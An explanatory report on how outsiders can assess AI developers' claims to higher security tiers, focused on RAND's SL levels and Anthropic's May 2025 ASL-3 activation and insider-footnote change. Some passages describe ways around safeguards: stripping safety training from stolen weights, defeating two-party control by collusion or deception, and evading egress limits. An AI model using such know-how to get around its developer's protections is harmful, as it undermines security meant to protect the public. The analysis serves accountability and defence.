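# Outside scrutiny of AI developers' claims to have reached higher security tiers

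## What a claim to a security tier asserts

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on managing the dangers of those models. Several of these policies promise stronger protection against theft for models that could help someone do more harm. A security tier is a named standard of such protection. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that a stricter tier, its ASL-3 Security Standard, was in force for a new model. Other developers have since made comparable claims about their own tiers. Outsiders can read these claims, but hardly any of them can inspect the protection itself, and two claims in nearly the same words may commit the companies to quite different things.

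### Weights, and what a thief gains

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and they hold nearly everything the training achieved. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), put the file for a leading model at terabytes and cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word-pieces in which such models read and write. Someone who steals the file avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but that is a much smaller secret, more people know it, and an attacker might work it out from the weights.

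Most people use a leading model through its developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests, block dangerous answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that thieves who stole the model file could run it on their own machines, bypassing both the monitoring and the safeguards.

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but these can be removed too. The evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users can undo the safety training with further training, or remove the code that prevents harmful uses. According to the report, stolen weights would probably pose similar risks, but the models would be more capable and might have none of the mitigations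 that apply to a deliberate release. A developer can repair a hosted model for every user at once, but cannot recall or repair a copy that someone else holds. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and pass the result on.

How often this has happened depends on whether leaks count. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which distinguishes leakage from theft, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

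Guarding every model as tightly as possible would be expensive and would slow research down. Staff would lose convenient access to the models they work on, and some measures require building data centres differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) argues for "proportional" protection, with the strictest safeguards on the riskiest models and more freedom for the rest. This usually takes the form of an if-then rule. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer applies enhanced security. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold. Theft mainly hurts the company's own business until a model crosses this threshold, after which strangers bear much of the harm. RAND gives this as the reason why security teams should not decide entirely among themselves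 how tightly to guard a model.

### RAND's five levels

RAND proposed a common scale, and developers and their critics still borrow its terms. Each level takes its meaning from the attacker a system should withstand:

- **SL1:** the system can likely thwart amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who fire off completely untargeted attacks.
- **SL2:** it can likely thwart most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, who spend moderate effort or have not singled out the target.
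- **SL3:** it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a class in which RAND also puts well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies.
- **SL4:** it can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5:** one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful of them.

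The tier definitions are hedged. A system that "likely" stops "most" operations of some class will let some of them through, and the wording for the highest tier is weaker still.

To decide which defences each level needed, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-ins. It then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in one operation against an average technology company. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop, then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Eight methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company preparing only for criminals may never have considered them. Each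 level includes everything in the levels below it. SL3 adds, among other things, two independent layers of security; SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight.

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. The threat model for SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark combines both sets. A company could implement just one set, spending heavily on defence against outside hackers and doing little about its own engineers. Its security would then exceed SL2 but fall short of SL3, a position for which RAND has no name.

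The levels are benchmarks, and RAND does not certify companies against them. It describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company may reach a level's goal with different measures. It may also adopt nearly every listed measure and still fail, because an attacker could steal a single forgotten copy of the weights from a less secure machine. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Claims to the higher levels are therefore less certain, even when a company has done the work, because it is less clear what those levels require.

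In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, concentrates on what companies would have to start years ahead, such as secure buildings and special hardware, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It describes the adversary as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

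RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights, while the Task Force's draft also covers research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models. A rival who learns how a laboratory trains its models may not need the weights, and that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for this know-how.

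### Five questions to put to a claim

A claim such as "our stricter tier is in force" does not specify what triggers the tier, which attackers are in scope, which controls the tier requires, who decides whether the company has met it, or what happens if the company has not.

A developer may raise its safeguards without having found that a model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers did so in 2025 because a model had set off an early warning or because they could not rule out that further tests would show it over a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. A good practical argument for this precaution is that someone can steal the weights while the tests are still running.

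Scope is the list of attackers the company promises to withstand. A careful policy also lists those it does not promise to withstand. Many defences work against everybody, so they may still stop an attacker who is out of scope, but a successful theft by that attacker would not break the promise. Scope also depends on how the policy defines each type of attacker. "Insider" might cover every employee, or only those without access to the weights, and the second definition leaves out the people best placed to steal them.

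On controls, a developer can name measures (two people must approve each access to the weights) or only a result (the weights are well protected). RAND saw a risk in both. A flexible framework lets a company follow the instructions and stay insecure, while a prescriptive one draws attention to the checklist and away from the company's particular weak points. For an outsider the named measure is easier to check, though even a named measure can be strong or feeble. Take a cap on outgoing data, which exploits the sheer size of the file. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file needs about 23 days to leave the building, and someone may notice. At a hundred megabytes per second it needs less than six hours. "We limit outgoing data" is true in both cases. (RAND's experts argued hotly over such caps; some thought them extremely useful, others ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate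 work.)

The same difficulty arises when a developer borrows another organisation's labels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of developers' policies from 2025, quotes one developer's caveat that when it aligns its levels with RAND's, it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. This use of the scale is legitimate given what RAND wrote about it, but a reader who looked up RAND's list of measures for that label would credit the company with promises it never made. A claim may also cover all or only some of the five settings in which RAND says weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installations that another organisation runs.

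A company's security staff, its board, a paid auditor or a regulator can decide whether the company has reached a tier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised external audits. A reviewer described as "independent" may still be part of the company. According to the same report, NVIDIA's framework sends the risk assessments of its highest-scoring models to an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee.

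The consequences of falling short also vary. Amazon's framework rules out public deployment of a model past a critical threshold without appropriate mitigations. Magic, a smaller developer, commits to applying security and other measures or halting development. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed for a period before the required safeguards were ready, during which the company would promptly take interim steps to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Withholding a model from release only partly addresses the risk of theft, because the model file is still on the company's servers. The most demanding consequence would be having to stop training the model or delete it.

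Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, truthfully announce on the same day that their stricter security tiers are in force. Even so, the two claims can assert very different things.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests cannot rule out the dangerous ability | Tests confirm the dangerous ability |
| Attackers in scope | Criminal groups and all staff | Criminal groups and staff who have no access to the weights |
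| Controls | Two-person approval for every access, wherever the weights are | "Appropriate measures" on Birch's own servers |
| Who decides | An outside auditor with access to the systems | Birch's head of security |
| If the standard is not met | The model goes offline and its weights into isolated storage | Birch writes an improvement plan |

Suppose an engineer who works with the weights every day copies them to a drive and sells it. This would breach Alder's published standard, and the company would have to withdraw its model. The theft would be just as damaging at Birch, but Birch's tier never covered the engineer, so the company could still say that the tier is in force.

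### Why outsiders seldom see the evidence

Companies have a real reason not to publish their defences in full, though that would be the obvious remedy. A plan showing where the weights are stored, which alarms monitor them and which exceptions remain open would save an attacker months of work. RAND accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share. Secrecy is one of the controls in its SL4 benchmark, which includes designating details of the weight-security system as sensitive. Anthropic's May 2025 policy accordingly promised to release key materials "with sensitive information removed".

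But a developer could also stay silent because it has no such defence, and a reader cannot tell which is the case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details are legitimately confidential, and concludes that transparency alone cannot justify trust in a developer's claims. It proposes that independent experts see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. It found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers that gave deeper access usually did so under a private contract, with considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessors could publish.

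Most observers therefore compare the wording of a policy with the wording of an announcement, check whether a company changed its standard shortly before declaring that it had met it, and watch for break-ins. A theft by an attacker the tier covers would be strong evidence against a claim, but a year without reported break-ins is only weak evidence for it. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

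## Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard and its activation in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and declared its two ASL-3 standards in force for the model. The Deployment Standard covers attempts by users to misuse the model, and the Security Standard covers attempts to steal its weights. Anthropic had published the Security Standard seven months earlier, so anyone could compare the declaration with the published text.

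### What the standard required

The text dates from version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which took effect on 15 October 2024. Version 2.1 followed on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The target, the lists of attackers and the four criteria are the same in all three versions, and Anthropic changed only a footnote on insiders in the Security Standard, in version 2.2. The company has since rewritten the whole policy, and version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

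Two capability thresholds required the standard. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model, funding and up to a year against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The activation concerned CBRN-3.

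For a model at either threshold, Anthropic would evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". No figure defines "highly" or "most". The attackers in scope were:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams
- the company's own employees, within the limits of the footnote
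- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

Anthropic excluded two groups of attackers from the standard's scope. The first was state programmes that specifically target the company, whether by developing new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee. The second was about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can exploit software flaws before anyone has had a chance to fix them.

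Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. A model at CBRN-3 helps novices, and state weapons programmes employ experts. This is a good argument about what the thief could do with the model, but it doesn't cover a state that steals the weights and then leaks them, sells them or gives them to a group that does need the help.

The original policy set a somewhat higher goal. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised security under which non-state attackers were unlikely to succeed and states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 omits the goal for states, and Anthropic logged the change as a clarification of which actors were in scope. Version 1.0 also named specific practices, such as sweeping the premises for intrusions and letting staff reach the weights only through managed interfaces.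 Version 2.0 replaced these with requirements that Anthropic described as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

Four criteria decided whether Anthropic had met the target. Threat modelling required it to work out who might attack, what they would go after and how, using tools such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The security frameworks criterion required it to align its controls with industry standards for access, the software and hardware supply chain, and monitoring. Anthropic also expected to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees in security or closely related work, the only control in the standard with a number. It was to follow guidance including RAND's report on weight security "where appropriate", which does not commit it to any of RAND's levels. For models on other companies' servers, Anthropic had to document how those models would meet the same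 criteria.

The remaining criterion concerns audits. Anthropic committed to "develop plans" to audit the design and implementation of its security programme and to share the findings with management. It expected the plans to include independent validation of its risk assessment, checks on whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and periodic attacks by well-regarded outside experts. Nothing in the standard requires a company to pass an audit. A company with good plans but no completed audit would satisfy this criterion, and so would one whose auditors had found serious gaps and told management about them.

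Anthropic's staff had to write up the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the "ultimate determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, received the decision before the company acted on it but had no vote. Outside experts would generally comment to improve later assessments, though Anthropic would "likely" ask them before deciding on high-stakes issues. The company also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year and notify a US government body when a model required more than the older ASL-2 standards.

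If the two officers could not make the case, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling. It could start with interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up, such as moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train models of equal or greater capability, and if a model already in training reached that level, it would pause the run until the Security Standard was in place.

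These are about the heaviest duties a developer could take on, and Anthropic expected to need the stronger ones rarely. They begin only when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that their own company has fallen short. Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards and so put the world at serious risk regardless of what Anthropic did. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

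### A precautionary activation

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed the standard. It called the activation a "precautionary and provisional action", as *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day in Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown some improvement on test tasks related to biological weapons but stayed far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for the ASL-2 standards. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that it could have them ready before it needed them and start refining them early.

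The tests of Opus 4 strengthened the case for ASL-3. The model clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, did not come near the thresholds of concern. Explaining the decision, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. It had already ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next tier up.

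"Precautionary" describes how sure Anthropic was about the model, but a reader could take it to mean that the safeguards were optional. The announcement is ambiguous: Anthropic wrote that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, but also that the policy required the higher standard for any model, such as Opus 4, that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The second statement fits version 2.2 of the policy better. If it is right, the safeguards were mandatory from the first day, and a shortfall in security would have obliged Anthropic to take interim measures or delete the weights.

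### The controls in the activation report

Anthropic published a 25-page report on the two standards with the launch. The report's account of the Deployment Standard describes classifiers that block help with biological weapons, along with monitoring and rewards for people who report jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards).

The security part starts from six kinds of attack: compromising an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with a supplier's software, breaking into an office, getting into a server or cloud account, expanding the access of a legitimate but limited login, and, as the last step, getting the data out. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to reduce these risks and described some of them.

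Two-party control is the measure that most directly protects the weights. An employee who needs access to them must log in with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorisation at the time, and the permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one account would still need the second person's approval, but two employees working together could get past the rule, as could one who deceives the approver.

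Binary allowlisting lets company devices run only approved programs. Anthropic claims only that, together with software that watches for intrusions, it blocks "less sophisticated malware". The company also tightened change management for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes now need extra reviews, authors must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

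Anthropic acknowledged that much of the rest is standard practice at security-conscious companies. It includes vetted hardware vendors, central logs with automated alerts, and decoy systems that help detect intruders. The report covers models on partners' servers in one table entry, which requires equivalent controls from the partner.

Anthropic presents the report's appendix as a full quotation of the standard from version 2.2, but the appendix has "binary allowlisting" where the policy has "binary authorization". Binary authorization usually refers to checking software before it runs on servers, whereas the control Anthropic described runs on employees' devices. This may be just a slip, and the item was only something Anthropic expected to include. Still, someone who checked the controls against the appendix would find a closer match than someone who checked them against the policy.

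Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and security-adjacent roles, and counted its staffing commitment as fulfilled. The figure is just above 5%, the bottom of the expected range. In a company of 1,000 people, for example, it would mean 52 employees, and the share would fall below 5% if three of them left and were not replaced. The result also depends on which jobs count as "security-adjacent", which the report does not define.

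The report contains more about audits than the standard required. Outside auditors examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions for improving it. The report does not name the auditors or give their findings. A design review can show that the plan is sound, but the controls have to be tested in use to find out whether staff follow it. For that testing, Anthropic pointed to continuing external reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report weaknesses. It also listed several certificates, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. Auditors examine a company before it gets these, but they apply general information security rules, so a certificate is no evidence that most of the listed attackers would fail to steal the weights.

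### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic had begun to limit egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure systems that hold the model weights, so that staff have time to notice a theft before it is complete. The company described this control as more experimental than the others.

The copying time is the file size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second the copy takes 80,000 seconds. The figures below are only illustrative, since the report gives neither the size of Opus 4 nor the limits in force.

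| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | about 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | about 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | about 93 days |

At the highest of these rates, a thief who starts on Friday evening has the whole file by Saturday afternoon. At the lowest, the theft takes three months, and security staff have that long to notice it. The right limit therefore depends on how fast they notice. If they need a week, the limit for this file has to stay below about 13 megabits a second, or about 7 if the thief first compresses the file to half its size.

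The company cannot set the limit very low, because the model also has to send answers to customers. If 10,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, the answers alone take up 16 megabits a second, more than the 13 in the example. A company can give customer traffic its own channel and inspect it, or set a separate limit for each machine, but a thief may then hide the data among the answers or send it out from many machines at once. An egress limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a disk.

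Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected that over time they would become low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic reported that setting the limits had forced it to understand how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Some of this caution was missing from press coverage. The subheading of *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) presented the limits as a way "to prevent anyone from stealing the entire model weights".

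Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An exception is a person or system that a control does not cover, often because the rule would get in the way of necessary work, and a bypass is a way around the control. Any large company is likely to have some, and how serious they are depends on where they are. An exception to two-party control on a machine that holds weights is serious, while an unapproved program on a meeting-room screen may hardly matter. Anthropic did not say how many it had or where they were, though revealing at least the locations would have helped attackers. It also planned to track more closely whether it was resolving exceptions on time, deal with new risks faster, and bring in outside experts more often. In the announcement, it said it would also keep working on protection against more sophisticated insiders.

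Anthropic said at the end of the report that it was not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it had considered. "In force" thus meant that the company judged its measures good enough for the target while knowing of exceptions it still had to remove. That is a reasonable way to run a security programme, but it makes the claim depend on a judgment about how much the exceptions mattered, and outsiders could not repeat that judgment.

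### First reactions

Much of the early commentary gave Anthropic credit. Perrigo called the launch the RSP's first real test and wrote that the company had kept to the policy so far. He described the policy as one of the few existing constraints on any AI company, but noted that Anthropic judged its own compliance and would face no outside penalty for breaking the policy except possible damage to its reputation. He also reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers and aimed to have defences that would deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

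Perrigo also reported Anthropic's argument that a voluntary policy gives a company a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, because it could lose customers if it can't release a model until they are ready. This is plausible and consistent with the early work on ASL-3. But the same commercial pressure could also lead a company to relax the standard, which is quicker than meeting it. Perrigo reported in general terms that critics feared companies would set such policies aside when they mattered most.

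Obsolete, the harshest of the early critics, nonetheless wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following through on most of its commitments and had added substantial safeguards without being certain that it needed them. A commenter on a copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* posted to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that every other company was far worse, because none of them admitted the risks or bothered with reasonable safeguards. A day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but objected to the late change on insiders, which he called "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). These writers relied on Anthropic's documents and its staff's statements, so their praise is not evidence that the controls worked.

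### The promise to define ASL-4

Obsolete's main charge concerned ASL-4, the next tier up. When Anthropic introduced its safety levels in September 2023, it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to do the same for each higher level. Rules for the next model would then always be ready, and the company would not have to guess at every level in advance.

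In the same document, Anthropic also made the promise more precise. Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the capabilities that called for ASL-4 and develop "warning sign" evaluations for them, which are tests designed to trigger slightly before a model becomes that capable. By "before it first trained", Anthropic meant before continuing a training run past the point where the ASL-3 tests were triggered, so the deadline fell during training, well before any release. This version did not include the ASL-4 security measures, which were covered by a separate rule. If a model came close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.

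Anthropic withdrew the promise in two steps. In version 2.0, it stopped using "ASL-3" for a kind of model and used the term only for a set of safeguards. It also dropped tests specified in advance and would instead argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from a threshold. In that version, it still promised to add the thresholds that would require ASL-4.

Version 2.1 contained such thresholds, including CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and AI R&D-5, the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. In the change log, Anthropic recorded that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define evaluations one level ahead. It argued that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so it was more sensible to reconsider the whole list at each upgrade. Section 5 of the new *Responsible Scaling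 Policy* therefore commits the company to add any thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient.

Opus 4 came out 52 days later. That day, Obsolete wrote that Anthropic "may have abandoned one of its earliest promises", because it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model while its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, as well as the old versions and descriptions of major changes on the company's website. After the article was published, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

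Obsolete included this response and clarified that the main version history on the website did not explicitly mention the dropped commitment, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss it. Obsolete stood by the rest of the charge because the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations. It also questioned the value of a commitment if the company could abandon it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

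A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a possible defence that Anthropic had not used. The company had not determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold, so perhaps it had not "reached" ASL-3 and the deadline for its promise had technically not arrived. This defence looks weak under the 2023 text, which tied the deadline to early-warning tests that were meant to trigger below the real threshold.

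A narrower version of the charge Obsolete first published holds up. The policy contained the thresholds on launch day, so Anthropic had something to assess Opus 4 against when it ruled out ASL-4. But the policy lacked the promised evaluations and the ASL-4 Security Standard. In Version 2.2, Anthropic said only that this standard would protect against theft by state-level adversaries and that it planned to add more information on ASL-4 in a future update. "Quietly" fairly describes the website but not the change log, where Anthropic stated the decision and its reasons.

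It is harder to tell whether Anthropic broke the promise or withdrew it in time. The company withdrew it before releasing Opus 4, but the deadline depended on when training passed the ASL-3 tests, and the activation report doesn't give that date. Even if Anthropic withdrew the promise in time, it did so before a model first approached ASL-3, when the promise would have mattered most.

### The five questions answered

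The May 2025 claim is fairly precise about attackers and about what happens if Anthropic falls short, but much less precise about which controls the company had to have. Anthropic decided internally that its controls were sufficient.

| Question | Answer for Claude Opus 4 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the tier? | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3 | Anthropic's published account of its tests |
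| Which attackers are in scope? | Non-state attackers apart from about ten elite groups, untargeted state programmes, and insiders without access to systems that process weights | The wording of version 2.2 |
| Which controls does it require? | Whatever achieves the target, under four broad criteria | A selection of the controls, as Anthropic described them, and general security certificates |
| Who decides whether the company has met it? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust are informed | The public report, but not the evidence behind it |
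| What happens if it has not? | Interim measures or, failing those, deletion of the weights; no training of equally capable models | Very little, unless Anthropic or a member of its staff disclosed the failure |

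## The insider-threat exclusion made eight days before activation

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it declared the ASL-3 Security Standard in force, Anthropic rewrote a footnote so that the standard had to protect against fewer of its own employees. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who objected the day after the launch, thought it might be large. He also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because the company was not meeting it.

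### The two versions of footnote 11

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy both list "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and qualify that term in footnote 11. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An insider had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state to be excluded, so an engineer who wanted to sell the weights or leak them in protest was in scope.

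In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk". It excluded insiders who are sophisticated or state-compromised, so either property is now enough for exclusion. It also defined "sophisticated" unusually, as having persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or being able to request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has neither kind of access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it covers a new researcher who may request an hour's access to these systems but not a skilled hacker in the finance department who may not.

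Anthropic put this definition only in the footnote. On its policy updates page, Anthropic describes version 2.2 as "a minor revision" that excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, and it used the same labels in the changelog at the back of the policy. Someone who reads only those summaries will probably picture a trained spy. Anthropic added to the confusion in the launch announcement by using "sophisticated" in its ordinary sense when it described its controls as aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors".

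Anthropic had long regarded the people covered by the exclusion as a risk to design against. In July 2023 it advised AI developers to build systems in which nobody has persistent access to critical environments and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. It noted that major technology companies already used this pattern, partly to guard against insiders. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, giving researchers tools that do not access the weights directly, and simulating insider attacks with outside testers. The two-party approval it reported in May 2025 follows the same design.

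Anthropic was therefore building defences against staff with access, but had stopped promising that they would be good enough. The new footnote changed what would count as falling short, though Anthropic may have kept every control it had on 13 May.

### Five cases under both wordings

| Who tries to take the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An office employee without access | In scope | In scope, as a basic insider |
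| A researcher who can request access | In scope, unless "most insider risk" leaves this person out | Out of scope, though the definitions overlap |
| An engineer with standing access | In scope, with the same reservation | Out of scope |
| A spy placed by a state | Out of scope if highly sophisticated, otherwise unclear | Out of scope, with or without access |
| A criminal group using a researcher's stolen credentials | In scope | Probably in scope |

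The reservation about version 2.1 comes from the word "most", which could have meant most insiders, most attempts or most of the total danger. If 30 out of 1,000 employees can reach the weights, controls that stop the other 970 would cover most insiders but perhaps very little of the danger, since the 30 are the ones who could easily steal the weights. The natural reading of "most insider risk" required Anthropic to do something effective about people with access, but it might not have required protection against a determined engineer.

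The definitions in version 2.2 leave the researcher's case unclear. Until someone approves a request, the researcher has no persistent or time-limited access, and so fits the definition of a basic insider. But the researcher can request access, which also fits the definition of a sophisticated insider. The exclusion presumably takes precedence, since otherwise the words about requesting access would have almost no effect. Anthropic also did not explain whether "can request" means being eligible for access or merely being able to submit the form. If it means the latter, and any employee may submit the form, hardly anyone is a basic insider.

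The change matters less for foreign states' agents than the footnotes suggest. In the main text of both versions, Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and gave "insider compromise" as an example. An unsophisticated agent of a foreign state was therefore out of scope under the main text of version 2.1 but apparently in scope under its footnote, which excluded only highly sophisticated ones. Version 2.2 removes this conflict, so Anthropic could fairly call its revision a clarification on this point.

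The criminal group is in scope in both versions, and a thief with a stolen password is not an insider in the usual sense. The activation report supports this reading, because Anthropic listed credential theft through phishing among the attacks it had prepared for. The case is harder to classify if the group bribes the researcher or threatens the researcher's family. Anthropic also listed the coercion of employees, but the person who takes the weights is then an insider with access, whom the footnote excludes. Corporate espionage teams raise the same problem, since they are in scope and may well recruit an employee.

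When the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the text in the next update. Outsiders cannot tell how the two would decide these cases. (Whether staff at partner companies count as insiders became a dispute of its own in late 2025.)

The change was "minor" in length, but the word understates its substance. The promise no longer covered an engineer who acts alone, for money or out of a grievance, and who has the shortest route to the weights. Anthropic did not change the aim in its executive summary of being highly protected against "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights", a category that includes such an engineer.

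The change also moved the standard further from RAND's SL3, which covers both crime syndicates and insiders. Version 2.1 was fairly close to SL3 in scope, covering organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insider risk. In version 2.2, Anthropic kept the outside groups but dropped insiders who can reach the weights, which puts its promise roughly between SL2 and SL3. However, Anthropic had not claimed to meet SL3, and its actual controls may be stronger than what it promised.

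### Anthropic's reasons

In the changelog, Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required the standard. At CBRN-3, it was concerned about a large number of users having access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk.

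Much of this is plausible. A working jailbreak can spread in a day to thousands of people, who need only an account to use it, whereas running stolen weights requires suitable hardware. But even if few employees could steal the weights, one who published them would give everyone a copy. A leak would also last longer than a jailbreak. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but no company can take back leaked weights. The changelog gives a reason to think employee theft is less likely than a jailbreak, but not that it would do less harm.

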